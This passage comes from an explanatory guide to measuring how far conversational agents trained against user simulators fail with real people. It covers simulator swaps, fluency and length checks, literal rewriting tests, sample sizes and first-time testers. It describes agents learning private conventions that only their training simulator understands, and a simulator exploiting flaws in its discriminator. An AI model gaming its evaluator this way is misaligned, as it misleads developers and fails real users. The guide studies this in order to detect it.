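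Swapping simulators can also reveal a difference between assistants that doesn't show up with the simulator used in training. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator and kept the starting model, judges and training algorithm the same. When tested with the prompted simulator, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained with the human-based simulator scored 88.7, so a developer who used only that test would have thought the two were equally good. When tested with the human-based simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. In the user study, people preferred the second assistant's responses 57.3% of the time (95% interval 53.4% to 61.1%).

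Short test conversations can also understate the problem. An assistant trained with another prompted simulator fell further behind as conversations with the human-based simulator went on.

The user study would need changes to measure inflation. After each comparison, the conversation continued from the reply the participant preferred, so later messages responded to a mixture of the two assistants. To measure an agent's success with real users, the team should assign each tester to one agent for the whole conversation and record whether the task succeeded.

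The result of a swap can also depend on when in training it is made. In *Not Every User Says It All*, each agent had an advantage with its own simulator after four epochs, but not after eight. By then, both agents scored 44.1% with the larger simulator, and the agent trained with the larger simulator did better with the smaller one. With only 34 test tasks, both patterns could be noise. A team should repeat the swap at several points in training, and preferably over several training runs, before treating such an advantage as co-adaptation. Even if the results are similar with every held-out simulator, the simulators may all understand a phrase that people don't.

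### Fluency, length and requests for clarification

Automatic scores for the agent's wording are even easier to run, but they miss more. A fluency score can catch repeated words and broken grammar, but not a normal sentence with a private meaning. In the image-picking game, making the messages more fluent barely reduced the inflation. Some scores don't even measure fluency well. Across Shi and colleagues' six simulators, perplexity had no significant correlation with people's fluency ratings (−0.21), although it correlated strongly with how varied they found the language (0.95).

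A score also becomes less reliable once training rewards it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained to sound human by fooling a discriminator, which is a model that classifies conversations as simulated or real. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the simulator exploited flaws in how the discriminator judged naturalness and became easier to distinguish from real users. Regularly retraining the discriminator prevented this. But the discriminator receives only the task and the user's messages, not the assistant's, so it can't detect when a simulated customer sensibly answers a question that no person would have understood.

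Message length can reveal clipped phrasing, but not an odd or ambiguous phrase of normal length. It can also change in the opposite direction from what a team expects, as it did with the GPT-3.5 negotiators, so a large change either way is a reason to read the messages.

People rarely ask for clarification, so counting their requests is a poor way to measure confusion. On 50 τ-bench tasks, Zhou and colleagues searched for phrases such as "what do you mean?" and found them in 0.8% of people's turns and none of the default simulator's. At that rate, 100 conversations with eight user turns each would contain about six requests, too few to show a modest increase. People may also guess instead of asking. A better check is to show testers some of the agent's questions after the conversation and ask what they thought each one meant. Asking during the conversation could change how they respond to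 the agent.

### Rewriting the agent's messages in plain words

Another possible check, though not an established method, is to have a person or a separate language model rewrite the agent's messages in plain, complete sentences without changing their literal content. If the trained simulator does worse with the rewritten messages, it was probably relying on a meaning attached to the original wording.

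For instance, "80 back?" might become "Do you want 80 back?", which still doesn't mention the card or the travel credit. Suppose the trained simulator's success drops from 0.98 to 0.65, while the untouched copy's rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Since the copy's success barely changed, the rewriting itself did little harm, and most of the trained simulator's drop comes from something it learned about the phrase. Without the copy, the team couldn't rule out that rewritten messages are harder for any simulator.

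The rewriting has to be literal. A language model doing the rewriting might understand the shorthand too and write "Should the £80 go to your card or become a credit?" This adds information missing from the original message, so the trained simulator would still succeed and the test would not detect the convention. Using a rewriter from a different model family might reduce this risk, but someone should still compare a sample of the rewritten messages with the originals.

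The test would also miss a private meaning that depends on which fact the agent mentions. The rewriter could change "Mike has a hat" to "Mike is wearing a hat", and a listener that had learned that mentioning the hat means it is yellow might still pick the right picture. For a separate measurement, a rewriter that knew what the agent was trying to find out could add information to make its questions clearer. The team could then give the clarified questions to people and measure how much their success improved.

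### How many people to test

Simulated conversations cost little, so researchers can run enough of them to measure S and C very precisely. With 10,000 independent conversations, a success rate of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of less than 0.01, so almost all the uncertainty is in the human rate.

In the invented results, the final agent succeeds 80% of the time with the untouched copy and 70% with people. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the team needs

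n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.10² ≈ 165

independent human conversations. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The required number rises quickly as the gap shrinks. If human success were 0.75, the team would need nearly 590 conversations.

Measuring growth takes more human conversations because the human rate before training is also uncertain. The team would need about 245 human conversations with each version of the agent to detect the growth of 0.12 in the example, and more than 2,000 with each to detect the 0.04 increase in the original simulator's error. The team can calculate the co-adaptation estimate of 0.08 without people, since both S and C come from simulators, but it still needs people to interpret the estimate.

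These figures assume independent conversations. If each person has m conversations, the team should multiply the total by roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant four tasks. With m = 4 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 165 conversations become about 215, from 54 people.

Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The simulated rates should come from the same set. Otherwise, a difference in task difficulty would count as inflation.

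### Why testers should be new to the agent

Repeated conversations have a more serious problem than correlation, because people also learn an agent's habits. Suppose 55% of people understand "80 back?" the first time. Those who misread it see the refund go to the wrong place, and in later conversations 90% of people understand it. If each tester has four conversations, average human success is

(0.55 + 3 × 0.90) / 4 ≈ 0.81.

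Compared with the trained simulator's 0.98, the inflation would appear to be 0.17 with these testers but is 0.43 with first-time users, because the testers have started to learn the private convention themselves. Mixing messages from different speakers, as in the image-picking game, limits this, but for a conversational agent the simplest solution is to give each tester one conversation, or to count only their first.

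Testers also shouldn't have read transcripts from training, because the simulator's replies can reveal what the agent meant. Task instructions can reveal it too. If a tester's instructions include a choice between a card refund and a travel credit, she can probably work out "80 back?" much more easily than a real customer. The instructions should give her goal, such as a refund to her card, without listing the options the agent will offer.

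If customers will use the agent every week, the team should also test people who already know it and report their results separately. The difference between their results and those of first-time testers shows how much people have to learn before the agent works well for them.
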